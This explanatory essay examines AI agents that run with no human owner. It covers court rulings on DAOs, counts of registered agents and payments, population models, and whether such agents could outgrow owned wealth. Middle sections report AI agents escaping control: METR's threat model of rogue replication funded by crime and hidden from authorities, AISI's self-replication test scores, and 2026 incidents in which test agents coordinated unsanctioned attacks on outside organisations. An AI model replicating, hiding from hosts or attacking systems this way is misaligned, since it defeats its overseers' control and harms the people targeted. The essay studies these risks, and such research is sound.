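The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar markets, had more success against a group that had tried to make itself impossible to regulate. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's company, bZeroX, had built a program on Ethereum that let people bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. US law requires retail trading of that kind to go through registered exchanges and requires the firms involved to check who their customers are. bZeroX met neither requirement. In August 2021 it handed control of the program to a DAO, later named Ooki. Kistner had told the community that when regulators asked the company to comply, it would be unable to, because it had given everything away.

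In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO in federal court in California. A plaintiff normally delivers court papers to an officer or registered agent, but Ooki DAO had no officers, agent or address. The CFTC instead submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum.

Judge William Orrick allowed this. Crypto investors and advocacy groups filed briefs objecting, arguing among other things that a DAO is a technology and not a body anyone can sue. In December 2022 Orrick told the CFTC to also serve at least one identifiable token holder, if it could, and it served Bean and Kistner. He then ruled that the service was valid. The DAO plainly knew about the case, since people had been discussing it in its forum.

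He also held that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association. Under California law, this is a group of people who share a purpose and act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires a court to treat them as one body. An unregistered hiking club can be one. Ooki's token holders acted under a single name and voted on how to run the trading program.

The CFTC counted only people who had voted with their tokens as members. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from this definition because she saw no basis for it in the statute and thought it would discourage people from taking part in governance. Her objection is strong, because under the definition even voting against breaking the law makes a person a member. The CFTC had sued only the DAO, so Judge Orrick did not have to decide what any single voter owed.

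Nobody appeared to defend the Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment against it, with a penalty of $643,542. He banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered it to take down its website. When a defendant defaults, the judge accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts, so no one tested the CFTC's description of how the group worked. The order could not delete the program from Ethereum.

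### Why the two rulings fit together

The two judges answered different questions. Willett had to decide whether a program was property, and found that Tornado Cash's pools were not. Orrick had to decide whether a group of people could be a defendant, and found that Ooki DAO could. Their answers also follow from a difference in the software, because Ooki's voters could change their program but Tornado Cash's voters could not change the pools. Under Willett's reasoning, Ooki's program might well have been property, since its voters controlled it. Under Orrick's reasoning, a regulator might have sued Tornado Cash's DAO over the register of relayers, although an order to stop the pools would have been useless. Most holders of Tornado Cash's tokens had never registered to vote, so they would not have been members under the CFTC's definition.

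Bean and Kistner mistakenly thought that handing control of their software to a crowd would leave no one in control. A crowd that votes still controls the software, and a court can identify that crowd.

### What the rulings would mean for an AI agent

Tornado Cash's pools cost nobody anything between uses, because each user pays the fee for their own transaction. The pools also make no choices. An AI agent does make choices, and someone has to pay to keep it running between uses. Each difference weakens the protection that the Fifth Circuit gave the pools.

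If an agent runs a language model on a rented machine, the hosting firm can shut it out, which is the power that Willett found missing in the Tornado Cash case. The rental is also a contract with at least one real company as a party. TEE_HEE's makers could not read its passwords, but they could unplug it, so under Willett's test it was like a vending machine. The coins in an agent's wallet, unlike the code of a pool, are plainly something people can own. The part of an agent most likely to benefit from the ruling is an unchangeable contract on the blockchain that holds its funds and pays them out by fixed rules.

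Sanctions might still not reach an ownerless agent for another reason. The 1977 statute covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so if an agent has no owner and no beneficiary, the Treasury would have to find some other foreign interest in it before blocking anything.

Willett's arguments about contracts and services also fit a passive program better than an agent. An agent can reject an offer, propose another price and start work without a prompt. It still couldn't be a party to a contract, but a judge would find it harder to call it a mere tool. If a court applied the requirement of human effort literally, a report that an AI agent writes and a company sells would not be a service, so sanctions on services would not cover it. A court would probably avoid this odd result by looking at the company that makes the sale, but there is no such company when an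 agent has nobody behind it.

The Ooki DAO case would help most against an agent that a group governs. The Spore.fun coin holders who voted on the traits of new agents are a little like Ooki's voters, although choosing a trait is very different from running a trading program. An agent whose only owner has died has no voters. A plaintiff could still serve the papers through its chat box, and the agent might reply. But Orrick accepted service through Ooki's chat box because people were reading the messages, and nobody would be reading the ones sent to this agent.

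Prosecutors could pursue a person who launches software alone, as well as a group, the way they pursued Storm, provided that he is alive and they can identify him. If he is dead or can't be identified, and no rule has named a responsible person in advance, a plaintiff can sue only the hosting firm.

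## How many ownerless agents there could be, and how much they could hold

How often a victim would have only the hosting firm to sue depends on how many ownerless agents there are. Nobody appears to have counted them, but researchers have counted registered agents, their wallets and their payments. Those figures are the best place to start, since an agent with its own money is the most likely to outlast its owner.

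### Registered agents

The largest counts come from ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents that reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. Whoever registers an agent receives a token that represents it and can point to a file describing the agent and listing its services. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains at the start of August 2026.

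Most of these entries probably have no working agent behind them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the 173,473 agents on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base as of 13 May. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, or about 12,000 agents in total, had both a valid file and at least one declared service. On Ethereum, 53% pointed to no file, and 446 bulk transactions had created almost half of the entries. The early entries were even less complete. Among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, only 2,144 pointed to a file, and structured details could be extracted for only 72 (*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, 2026).

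Even the total number of agents is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 agents on Base in May, but Jin and colleagues found only 40,591 there in August, although the number of registrations should grow over time. The counts probably differ because Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain's own records, while Jin and colleagues used totals from a public registry service that may omit some entries.

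Every registered agent has an owner in one sense, because some wallet address holds its token. But an address doesn't show whether the person behind it is alive, still has the key or remembers the agent. The register therefore can't show how many of the 12,000 agents with declared services have lost their owners.

### Wallets and payments

Jin and colleagues also sampled 605 wallets belonging to agents that offer tools to other software, on the three blockchains with the most such agents. Of these, 445 had sent at least one transaction between January and the start of August. Applying each blockchain's rate to all its agents of this kind gives roughly 10,000 with an active wallet, but one transaction in seven months is a low threshold for calling a wallet active. Some of the activity may also be a person's own trading, because the researchers used the owner's address when an agent had no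 separate wallet. Even when a wallet is busy, a human may still be approving its payments.

Nobody seems to have published a total for the money in agents' wallets, and it would be difficult to calculate. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label and found only 11 agent treasuries on the Solana blockchain whose trading it could publicly attribute. Developers told the researchers that the vast majority of the more than 17,000 agents launched on one platform were simple connections to other services and did not trade autonomously.

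Payments are easier to see but also easier to fake. Most of the published figures concern x402, a protocol that lets software pay a small sum in stablecoins each time it uses an online service. Jin and colleagues recorded 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049, or an average of about 5.5 cents each.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million, made over 280 days ending in June 2026. In 21% of them, the payer and recipient were the same wallet, or both belonged to a closed group that no money ever left. Another 64% passed between linked wallets, which might belong to a single operator or to a company that manages wallets for its customers. Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within the same two seconds.

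Faking payments costs little because an intermediary usually pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583. They put the value of independent trade between $187,861, which demonstrably reached a service in the protocol's public catalogue, and $20.3 million. We can't infer much about income from so wide a range, but it is a good reason to distrust headline totals. In *Trust Without Trusting*, for example, Kroehl (2026) repeats one marketplace's report of 69,000 bots and 165 million transactions as proof that agents already trade at scale. Kroehl's company sells a way of establishing trust between agents, and the figures don't show how many of those bots were paying each other on one operator's behalf.

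None of these counts approximates the number of ownerless agents. A registered agent may never have run, and an active one usually has a person watching its results. An ownerless agent could also be missing from every count, for example if it sells translations through an ordinary website and keeps its earnings in an unregistered wallet.

### A simple model

Without a count, the number of ownerless agents has to come from a model. The simplest one is:

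agents alive = arrivals per year × average life in years

The number of ownerless agents running at any time is the rate at which agents lose their last human controller, multiplied by the average time they keep running afterwards, until they run out of money, break down or lose their server. In the same way, a hospital that admits 10 patients a day and keeps each for five days has 50 patients. The formula is exact only if both the rate and the average time stay steady for long enough.

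The table applies it to the four routes. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible in late 2026. The 10,000 agents in the abandonment row come from the two rough counts above.

| Route | Assumption | Arrivals a year | Average life | Alive at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Owners drop a fifth of 10,000 agents each year, and most of the agents have little money | 2,000 | 0.1 years | 200 |
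| Deliberate lockout | About two launchers a week lock themselves out and prepay some computing | 100 | 0.5 years | 50 |
| Company with no human member | Few founders go to the trouble, but those who do fund the agent properly | 5 | 2 years | 10 |
| Escape | Operators find nearly all escaped agents within days | 20 | 0.02 years | Fewer than 1 |

The total is about 260. Doubling either the arrivals or the average life would double any row, but the average life is less certain. The number of abandoned agents might be wrong by a factor of ten, while the life of one abandoned agent could be anything from a few days to several decades, as the earlier budget for a dead man's agent showed.

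A few agents that pay their own way can also dominate the average. Suppose that most abandoned agents still stop after about five weeks, but some cover their costs and last ten years. With 2,000 arrivals a year, the results are:

| Share of abandoned agents that last ten years | Average life | Abandoned agents alive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 years | 200 |
| 1% | 0.2 years | 400 |
| 5% | 0.6 years | 1,200 |
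| 20% | 2.1 years | 4,200 |

If 1% of agents can support themselves, these long-lived agents already make up half the total. That share is therefore the input most worth measuring. It also has the weakest evidence, because the best accounts of working agents so far come from the agents' own blogs.

The long-lived agents would take a decade to reach these numbers. ERC-8004 is less than a year old, so today's figure should be close to the first row, even if the last row eventually proves right.

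### From numbers to shares

The number of ownerless agents is a poor guide to their power, partly because agents are hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and consults agents from several other companies. Months later, investigators trace illegal network access to the house, and nobody can say how many AI actors took part. An ownerless agent could also split into a thousand copies overnight without becoming richer. What it can buy and how much computing it uses are better measures of its power.

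At the $1 an hour that MiniMax gave as the price of running one of its models, an agent running nonstop costs $8,760 a year, and the 1,200 abandoned agents in the 5% case would cost about $10.5 million a year. If all the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues recorded on Base had paid for agents' computing, they would have kept fewer than 900 agents running around the clock. Agents also earn money in other ways, such as trading and issuing coins, but this limit is a useful check on claims that large numbers of them already support themselves by selling services.

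The 1,200 abandoned agents together would use little computing by the standards of the AI companies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) note in *Ecology of AI Agents* that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. While that project lasted, it probably used more computing than the abandoned agents would.

These totals could grow as agents multiply. Arbel and colleagues cite a prediction by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that there will be billions of agents. If there were one billion and 1% of them, ten million, had their own money, about 1.2 million abandoned agents would be running with the other assumptions unchanged. That is 0.12% of all agents, and they would use 0.12% of all agents' computing if they used as much as the average agent. If each held $114,072, as Spore.fun's original agent did in May 2025, together they would hold about $136 billion. That is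 less than 0.1% of the world's private wealth, which is several hundred trillion dollars.

Averages may be misleading because crypto fortunes are so uneven. Truth Terminal's wallet was worth $43 million on paper in January 2025, more than 350 times as much as that Spore.fun agent's. One ownerless agent with a wallet that size could hold more than hundreds of ordinary ones combined. These shares also describe a single point in time, and they would rise if ownerless agents' wealth grew faster than everyone else's.

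### Agents that make more agents

The model assumes that agents become ownerless only when their owners die or walk away. This assumption fails if agents can create other agents without permission, because the number of new ownerless agents then depends on how many are already running.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, did much of the early work on this possibility. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a set of abilities that included making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. The definition did not require the AI to be able to steal its own model from its developer, since the model might leak or someone else might steal it. That choice matters more now that anyone can download capable models, because an agent running one of them doesn't need to steal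 it.

In a 2024 threat model of "rogue replication", METR found no decisive barrier to a population of thousands or even millions of agents, each able to do about as much work as a person. METR assumed that agents could earn money from crime such as email fraud, spend it on processors, and spread the processors over enough hidden sites that the authorities could not shut them all down. This is better read as a claim that nothing obvious would stop the growth once an agent could do all these steps, because a range from thousands to millions is too wide to be a forecast.

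Later evidence is mixed on whether agents can do the tasks that replication requires. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* put the necessary ability at tasks that take people weeks, and noted that GPT-5 managed software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. By METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. But they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An agent needs those skills when hosting firms and police are trying to remove it, so success at long programming tasks is now weaker evidence of the ability to replicate than it seemed in 2025. METR doesn't expect the weakness to last. It predicts that rogue deployments, meaning agents running without permission, will become substantially more robust "in the coming months", as quoted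 by Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

Crawley and Tanaka turn the question into a population model like those that ecologists use for animals. Each agent tries to set up more agents, and the population grows if

agents added per success × chance of success > fraction lost

over the same period. Suppose that a success adds two agents and that the population loses a fifth of its members each week. The break-even chance of success is then 10%. At 5%, the population shrinks by about a tenth a week and soon disappears. At 15%, it grows by about a tenth a week and becomes a thousand times larger in 16 months. A small improvement in skill near the break-even point therefore matters far more than a large one well below it.

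Their main result is that if larger groups of cooperating agents succeed more often, say 5,000 rather than 50, the same agents may die out when there are few of them and spread when there are many. Safety tests on a handful of agents would miss this. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory, and two of its assumptions favour growth: computing does not become scarce as the population expands, and each agent's risk of removal stays the same. That risk would probably rise with numbers, because a larger population should be easier to notice and the owners of hacked machines have strong reasons to act. The model can include a rising risk, but nobody has the data to say how much it would rise.

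### What the UK's tests found

The best measurements of models' chance of replicating themselves come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the component skills, such as obtaining computing power independently, in controlled environments. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

A 60% score on the components is far from a 60% chance of replicating. If replicating took five steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would finish about 8% of its attempts, just short of the 10% break-even point in the example above. At 90% a step, it would finish about 59%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can often try again, so these percentages show only how quickly the overall chance could rise as the chance at each step improves.

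AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at the time, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), officials stressed that these were controlled tests. AISI released the results in December 2025 and does not seem to have published a newer score. Models have improved so much since then that the 60% is probably out of date, and the judgement about real-world conditions may be too.

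### The laboratory agents of 2026

Agents did reach outside systems in 2026, but from inside the organisations running them. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Crawley and Tanaka describe how the agents set up a message board on OpenAI's internal systems, shared the weaknesses they had found and coordinated their attacks. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

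AISI discovered its own case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of cyber skills. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters.

None of these agents was ownerless, because OpenAI and AISI ran them, could stop them, and could be held responsible for the damage. The incidents therefore don't add to the table's count of ownerless agents, although OpenAI took about a week after the attack began to work out that its own agents were responsible. They do affect the estimate from Crawley and Tanaka's model, because hundreds of agents cooperated on a break-in that nobody had asked for. If agents on machines that nobody was watching cooperated in the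 same way, that could raise their chance of adding more.

### What a serious forecast would need

No one appears to have published a forecast of ownerless agents that gives probabilities and a date for checking it. The closest thing is a scenario, the "Rogue Replication Timeline", which builds on *AI 2027*. In it, self-replicating agents appear in mid-2026 after the release of a capable open model, and number about 100,000 by November and about a million in early 2027. Its writer imagines 70% of them pursuing income and 3% pursuing destruction. With a month to go, no published measurement shows a population near that size. Scenarios are meant to illustrate possibilities, so missing its dates doesn't refute this one, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate.

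The most useful missing number is how long agents last without their owners, and researchers could get it fairly cheaply. They could take a few hundred agents with their own wallets, check every month which were still running, and ask each registered owner to sign a message with the key. Some owners who never replied would merely be busy, so the result would be an upper limit on abandonment. For the agents that kept running, the researchers would need to separate real customers from the operator's own wallets, as Ling and colleagues did for payments. A forecast of replicating agents would also need a realistic estimate of how quickly hosting firms and the police remove them, which laboratory tests of the agents' skills cannot provide.

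The estimate should rise sharply if an agent that nobody could control covered all its costs for a year without subsidy, because that would show that the long lives in the second table are possible. If an agent replicated itself completely and without help in a realistic AISI test, that would be a reason to stop treating escape as the smallest row. The estimate should fall if unattended agents' wallets turned out to empty within weeks, or if the firms that rent out computers in exchange for crypto began checking their customers' identities.

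## Whether agents that pay no owner would grow faster

Even a small group of ownerless agents could become important if its wealth grew faster than everyone else's for long enough. There is a simple argument that it would. An agent with an owner hands over part of its profit, and the owner spends some of that money on rent, food and holidays. An agent with no beneficiary can put all its profit into computing, copies of itself or other investments, so if the two are equally good at business, the ownerless agent's wealth will grow faster.

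### The growth formula

Suppose owned agents earn a yearly return r_o on their wealth and ownerless agents earn r_u. The payout share, c, is the part of the owned agents' profit that goes to humans and that they consume. Owned wealth then grows at (1 − c)r_o a year, since only the rest of the profit stays invested, while ownerless wealth grows at r_u. The ratio of ownerless to owned wealth therefore grows each year at

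r_u − (1 − c)r_o

If ownerless agents start with 0.01% of all wealth, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's has to grow about 10,000-fold before the two are equal. The number of years this takes is 9.21 (the natural logarithm of 10,000) divided by the ratio's annual growth rate.

| Ownerless return | Owned return | Payout share | Growth of the ratio | Time until the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
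| 20% | 20% | 25% | 5% a year | About 184 years |
| 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% a year | About 37 years |
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.4% a year | About 2,300 years |
| 14% | 20% | 25% | −1% a year | Never |

These figures assume that profits compound continuously. If agents reinvested only once a year, the 184 years would become 216 and the 37 years 69. The starting share is also generous, because 0.01% of the world's private wealth is tens of billions of dollars, far more than ownerless agents are likely to hold today. Starting with a tenth as much would add 46 years at 5% growth.

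The more of the profit owners consume, the less ownerless agents need to earn to grow as fast as owned ones. If owners consume 25% of the profit, ownerless agents keep pace by earning at least 75% of the owned agents' return. If owners consume only 2%, ownerless agents must earn 98% of that return, so even a small disadvantage could make them fall behind.

The 37-year result also makes the odd assumption that people consume a larger share of their wealth as returns rise. With a payout share of 25%, people consume 5% of owned wealth a year at a 20% return and 25% at a 100% return. If they kept consuming 5% as returns rose, the ratio would grow at 5% a year whatever the return, and equality would still take 184 years.

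### Patient savers

Economists have long studied a version of this argument in which the savers are households. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) models households that live forever and differ in patience, meaning how much they value future consumption compared with present consumption. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. The economist Takashi Hayashi describes a more extreme split when the interest rate never changes, in which some households' wealth grows without limit and the others' shrinks to nothing or to a subsistence level. An agent that never consumes is the most patient saver possible.

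The result is less certain when new people keep arriving. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy that new households enter with no wealth. They find that the most patient households may end up with all the capital, or less patient ones may keep some of it.

In today's economy, patient savers also push down their own returns as they accumulate capital, which the formula ignores. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of hammers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra one earns its owner less, while workers become more valuable because they have plenty of tools. An ownerless agent that spent a century building factories in such an economy would therefore lower its own returns and raise wages. People could save part of their higher wages,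 which would add to owned wealth.

Trammell expects this correction to fail once machines can do all the work, because adding robots would no longer require adding workers. Nearly everything would then eventually belong to people who were rich at the time of the change, or their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most and invested for the long run. The payout argument depends on that kind of economy, or one close to it. While human labour remains scarce, high returns don't last as capital accumulates, and the 184 years would probably be much longer.

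### Why saving is not enough

A saver who reinvests everything can still lose it through bad investments. In a 1992 model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, every investor saves the same share of wealth, so only their choice of investments matters. The investors who come to dominate judge the odds correctly and follow what gamblers call the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets.

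For example, a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling each stake and a 40% chance of losing it. If she follows the Kelly rule, she stakes 20% of her wealth each time, and it grows by about 2% a bet in the long run. If she stakes half her wealth, it shrinks by about 3% a bet, although the odds are in her favour. An ownerless agent that stakes half its wealth each time will fall behind an owner who stakes 20% and spends a little of the winnings.

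In later work in the same line, investors choose how much to save, and patience can make up for bad forecasts. So an agent that never consumes could survive with somewhat worse judgement than its rivals. How much worse depends on the share its rivals pay out, as in the formula.

Blume and Easley have also modelled firms whose size depends on the earnings they have kept, as the payout argument assumes. Real companies can also grow by selling new shares or borrowing, even while they pay dividends. An owned agent that pays its owner every month can therefore still expand quickly if investors trust it. But that money has to come from someone else's savings, so outside funding helps one owned agent more than it helps owned agents as a whole.

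### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend, considered a broader form of the question in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). He proposed that whatever an AI with goals unlike ours could do to influence the long-run future, a similar-sized group of humans could also do, and gain about as much influence. The name comes from a game theory argument about board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

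Applied to money, the assumption means that if an ownerless agent can get rich by reinvesting, people can do the same. Consumption is an exception, because people want to spend some of their money now. Christiano therefore counted only people's long-term preferences. He thought that their interest in the present might give the AI a one-time advantage but would not change the contest after that.

This seems to conflict with the formula, in which the advantage grows every year. The two agree if we don't treat owners as a single group with one average payout share. Suppose that people who reinvest everything own a tenth of all wealth, and ownerless agents own 0.01%. If both earn the same return, these people will always have 1,000 times as much as the agents. The share held by owners who spend their profits shrinks, and nearly all of what they lose goes to the owners who reinvest. The ownerless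 agents end up with about 0.1% of all wealth.

Ownerless agents could still overtake these patient owners if the owners spent a little of their profit. At a 20% return, with the owners spending 2% of their profit, this would take about 1,700 years. The main weakness of the payout argument is that ownerless agents have to outgrow the thriftiest owners, so the average owner's spending is a poor guide to how long that would take.

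In the comments, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could remove much of the future's potential value. He also thought people would make mistakes that an obedient AI would go along with and a rival could exploit. Christiano replied that he too worried about people misusing their resources, for instance by giving them to an AI with different goals because it seemed a good idea at the time. A launcher who sends money to an agent with no beneficiary is giving away resources in this way on a small scale.

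### How patient owners are

Rich people in the United States already save so much that Amir Sufi of the University of Chicago and his co-authors describe a "saving glut of the rich". Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that AI shifts income towards owners of capital who save a lot. If he is right, the payout share of owned agents should fall as AI spreads, because more of the profit goes to people who don't need to spend it.

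Owners may also save more because they expect the race. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that believe AI will soon replace human labour and that richer households will control more of it. In the simplest version, a household that is 10% richer when the AI arrives gets 10% more AI labour. Each household therefore saves more to get ahead of the others, but none gets ahead because they all do the same. A forum summary, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, reports that interest rates in the model could reach 10–16% as a result. The households are theoretical, but rich owners who feared that ownerless agents would outgrow them would have the same reason to spend less.

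Institutions with human beneficiaries, such as universities and foundations, can be patient investors. Trammell cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the fund. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year. With a 20% return, that minimum is 25% of the return, the same payout share as in the 184-year case, but with a 100% return it is only 5%. Family trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital can save an even larger share.

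Ownerless agents have no heirs to squander their money, an advantage over families that the formula does not capture. Trammell points out that heirs periodically squander family fortunes, and he thinks a family that did so in a fully automated economy could never recover, because it would have no wages to rebuild from. He expects wealthy people to respond by placing tighter limits on what their descendants can do with the money, and AI may make such limits easier to enforce.

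### What the 2026 models add

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which AI systems own capital. Production needs physical equipment, including computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. In one scenario, AI outdoes people at every task and manages its own income but respects human property. People and AI both accumulate equipment, and AI's share tends towards 100%.

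This result supports the payout argument less than it appears to. The human side of the economy falls behind mainly because it relies on human thinkers, perhaps with AI as a tool, while the other side has AI that keeps improving. The result does not come from AI spending less, since Growiec and colleagues leave saving behaviour unspecified. People who owned robots run by loyal AI would not fall behind for that reason. The scenario shows what could happen if people lost the use of advanced AI altogether, which would be worse than having some ownerless agents around.

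In another of their results, once AI can do all the thinking, thinking becomes abundant and equipment becomes scarce, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns the equipment and the share earned by AI software falls towards zero. An ownerless agent whose only assets were its code and a crypto wallet might do well for a while, but to keep its share it would need to own chips, robots and power plants, which, unlike a wallet, have a physical location.

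A reader commenting on Trammell's essay makes a stronger case for AI-owned capital. Rapid change, the reader argues, creates new kinds of capital that ordinary investors can't simply buy through an index fund, and AI will know more about these kinds of capital than people do. In the formula, this would raise r_u. But an owned agent would know as much as an ownerless one, and Trammell expects everyone with the same budget to get equally good AI advice. Ownerless agents would therefore have an edge only if owned agents failed to use what they know for their owners.

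### Credit, protection and tax

An ownerless agent is likely to earn less in some ways. Suppose an owned agent and an ownerless agent each have $1 million and can earn 20% on whatever they invest. The owned agent borrows another $1 million at 8%, which raises its return on its own money to 32%. After its owner consumes a quarter of the profit, its wealth still grows at 24% a year. The ownerless agent can't find a lender, because nobody could be sued if it failed to repay. Its wealth grows at only 20%, even though it pays nothing to an owner.

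Protection matters as much as credit. *Keeping capital is the challenge* says people invest partly because the law will step in if someone steals their shares, and a large financial institution may even fight for them. An agent that is not a legal person can't go to court. Losses from theft, frozen accounts and lost keys are subtracted from r_u, so if they averaged 5% of the agent's wealth a year, they would cancel the whole advantage in the 184-year case. An ownerless agent would also usually start small, and Trammell notes that many of the fastest-growing private firms are open only to large investors.

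A tax on profits slows both groups but doesn't remove the gap. The effect is very different if ownerless agents escape the tax. The following figures assume a 20% return, owners who consume a quarter of what is left after tax, and a government that gives the revenue to people who spend it:

| Tax on profits | Growth of the ratio | Time until the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% a year | About 184 years |
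| 40% on all agents | 3% a year | About 307 years |
| 40% on owned agents only | 11% a year | About 84 years |

The last row matters because many proposals for sharing the gains from AI involve taxing capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution. Growiec and colleagues favour either giving everyone a stake in capital or paying everyone an income out of capital taxes. Such schemes deliberately increase the share of profit that people consume. A country that taxed owned agents heavily for the public's benefit but failed to tax ownerless ones would help the ownerless ones grow.

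Consumption and inheritance taxes would not reach an ownerless agent that never consumes anything and never dies. English kings had the same problem with the medieval Church, which never died and so never owed the payments that lords collected when a tenant's heir took over his land. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain restricted the Church's acquisition of land in 1279. A modern equivalent would be to apply the 5% spending rule for foundations to ownerless agents. At a 20% return, the rule would exactly cancel their advantage over owners with a payout share of 25%. At a 100% return, Trammell's general criticism of the rule would apply, since spending 5% would hardly slow their growth.

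Arbel and colleagues suggest that taxes may discourage AI less than they discourage people, because AI may have no clear sense of leisure and so no reason to work less. That makes ownerless agents attractive to tax, and taxing them would in effect make the public their beneficiary.

### What an agent would want growth for

All of this assumes that an ownerless agent tries to grow, and most would have no reason to. An abandoned agent that translates documents might keep working and let its fees sit in its wallet, earning nothing. If the most profitable agent in the earlier budget did this, starting with $5,000 and adding $137 a month, its savings would grow by 33% in the first year but by only 3% a year after 30 years. The exponential growth in the formula happens only if the agent reinvests what it earns.

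An agent might seek growth because of its instructions, for example if the person who launched it told it to make as much money as it could and then died. It might also seek money as a means, since money helps with almost any goal. Neither reason requires anyone to benefit. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success", whatever reasoning or motive lay behind them. An agent that happened to reinvest well would outgrow the others even if it had no desire to grow.

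Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will favour AI agents that behave selfishly, in the sense of spreading themselves at others' expense, without anyone intending it. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three conditions because they differ in their goals and skills, developers build new ones from old ones, and people copy the successful ones more. His example of selfish behaviour without a plan is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

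Hendrycks is mostly concerned with companies that adopt ever more ruthless agents, and those agents have owners. People choose which of them to copy, so being useful to people, or seeming to be, is a good way for an agent to spread. An ownerless agent has to copy itself or persuade somebody to copy it. Perhaps a few hundred are running at present, and most do not copy themselves, so selection among them is weak. It would become strong if agents could replicate cheaply and their copies differed in how much they reinvested.

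Selection might not favour agents that keep all their profit, either. An agent that gave a twentieth of its profit to the town that hosted its servers would grow a little more slowly than one that gave nothing, but it would have people to speak up for it when the authorities tried to switch it off.

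## Delaware and Argentina: bills for companies run by AI

An ownerless agent can't borrow or go to court, but a company could do both for it. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina each proposed a kind of company that AI would run. These bills deal with AI directly, whereas a founder who uses a zero-member LLC has to stretch a law written for people. Both bills keep a role for humans, though Delaware's is smaller than the bill's supporters suggest and Argentina's is larger than the president suggested.

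Delaware's plan began with a joint resolution that the governor signed in July 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*. The resolution called for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for a limited time. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is the proposed law, in a draft dated 2 June that names no sponsor. A lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger wrote the legislation, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*.

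### Who is in the company

The draft calls the new form an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. It has exactly one member, either a living person or a corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC formed in Delaware. The member chooses an AI agent as the company's manager. The agent runs the business and must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The member can retrain or alter the agent. If the company loses its agent, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

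The member must also name a living person as its representative. The company's registered agent keeps that person's contact details and forwards legal papers to them. The registered agent must be a business that already serves more than 50 ordinary companies and has someone in its Delaware office during working hours. Someone suing an AIC could therefore deliver the papers to its registered agent, whereas the CFTC had to serve Ooki DAO through a chat box.

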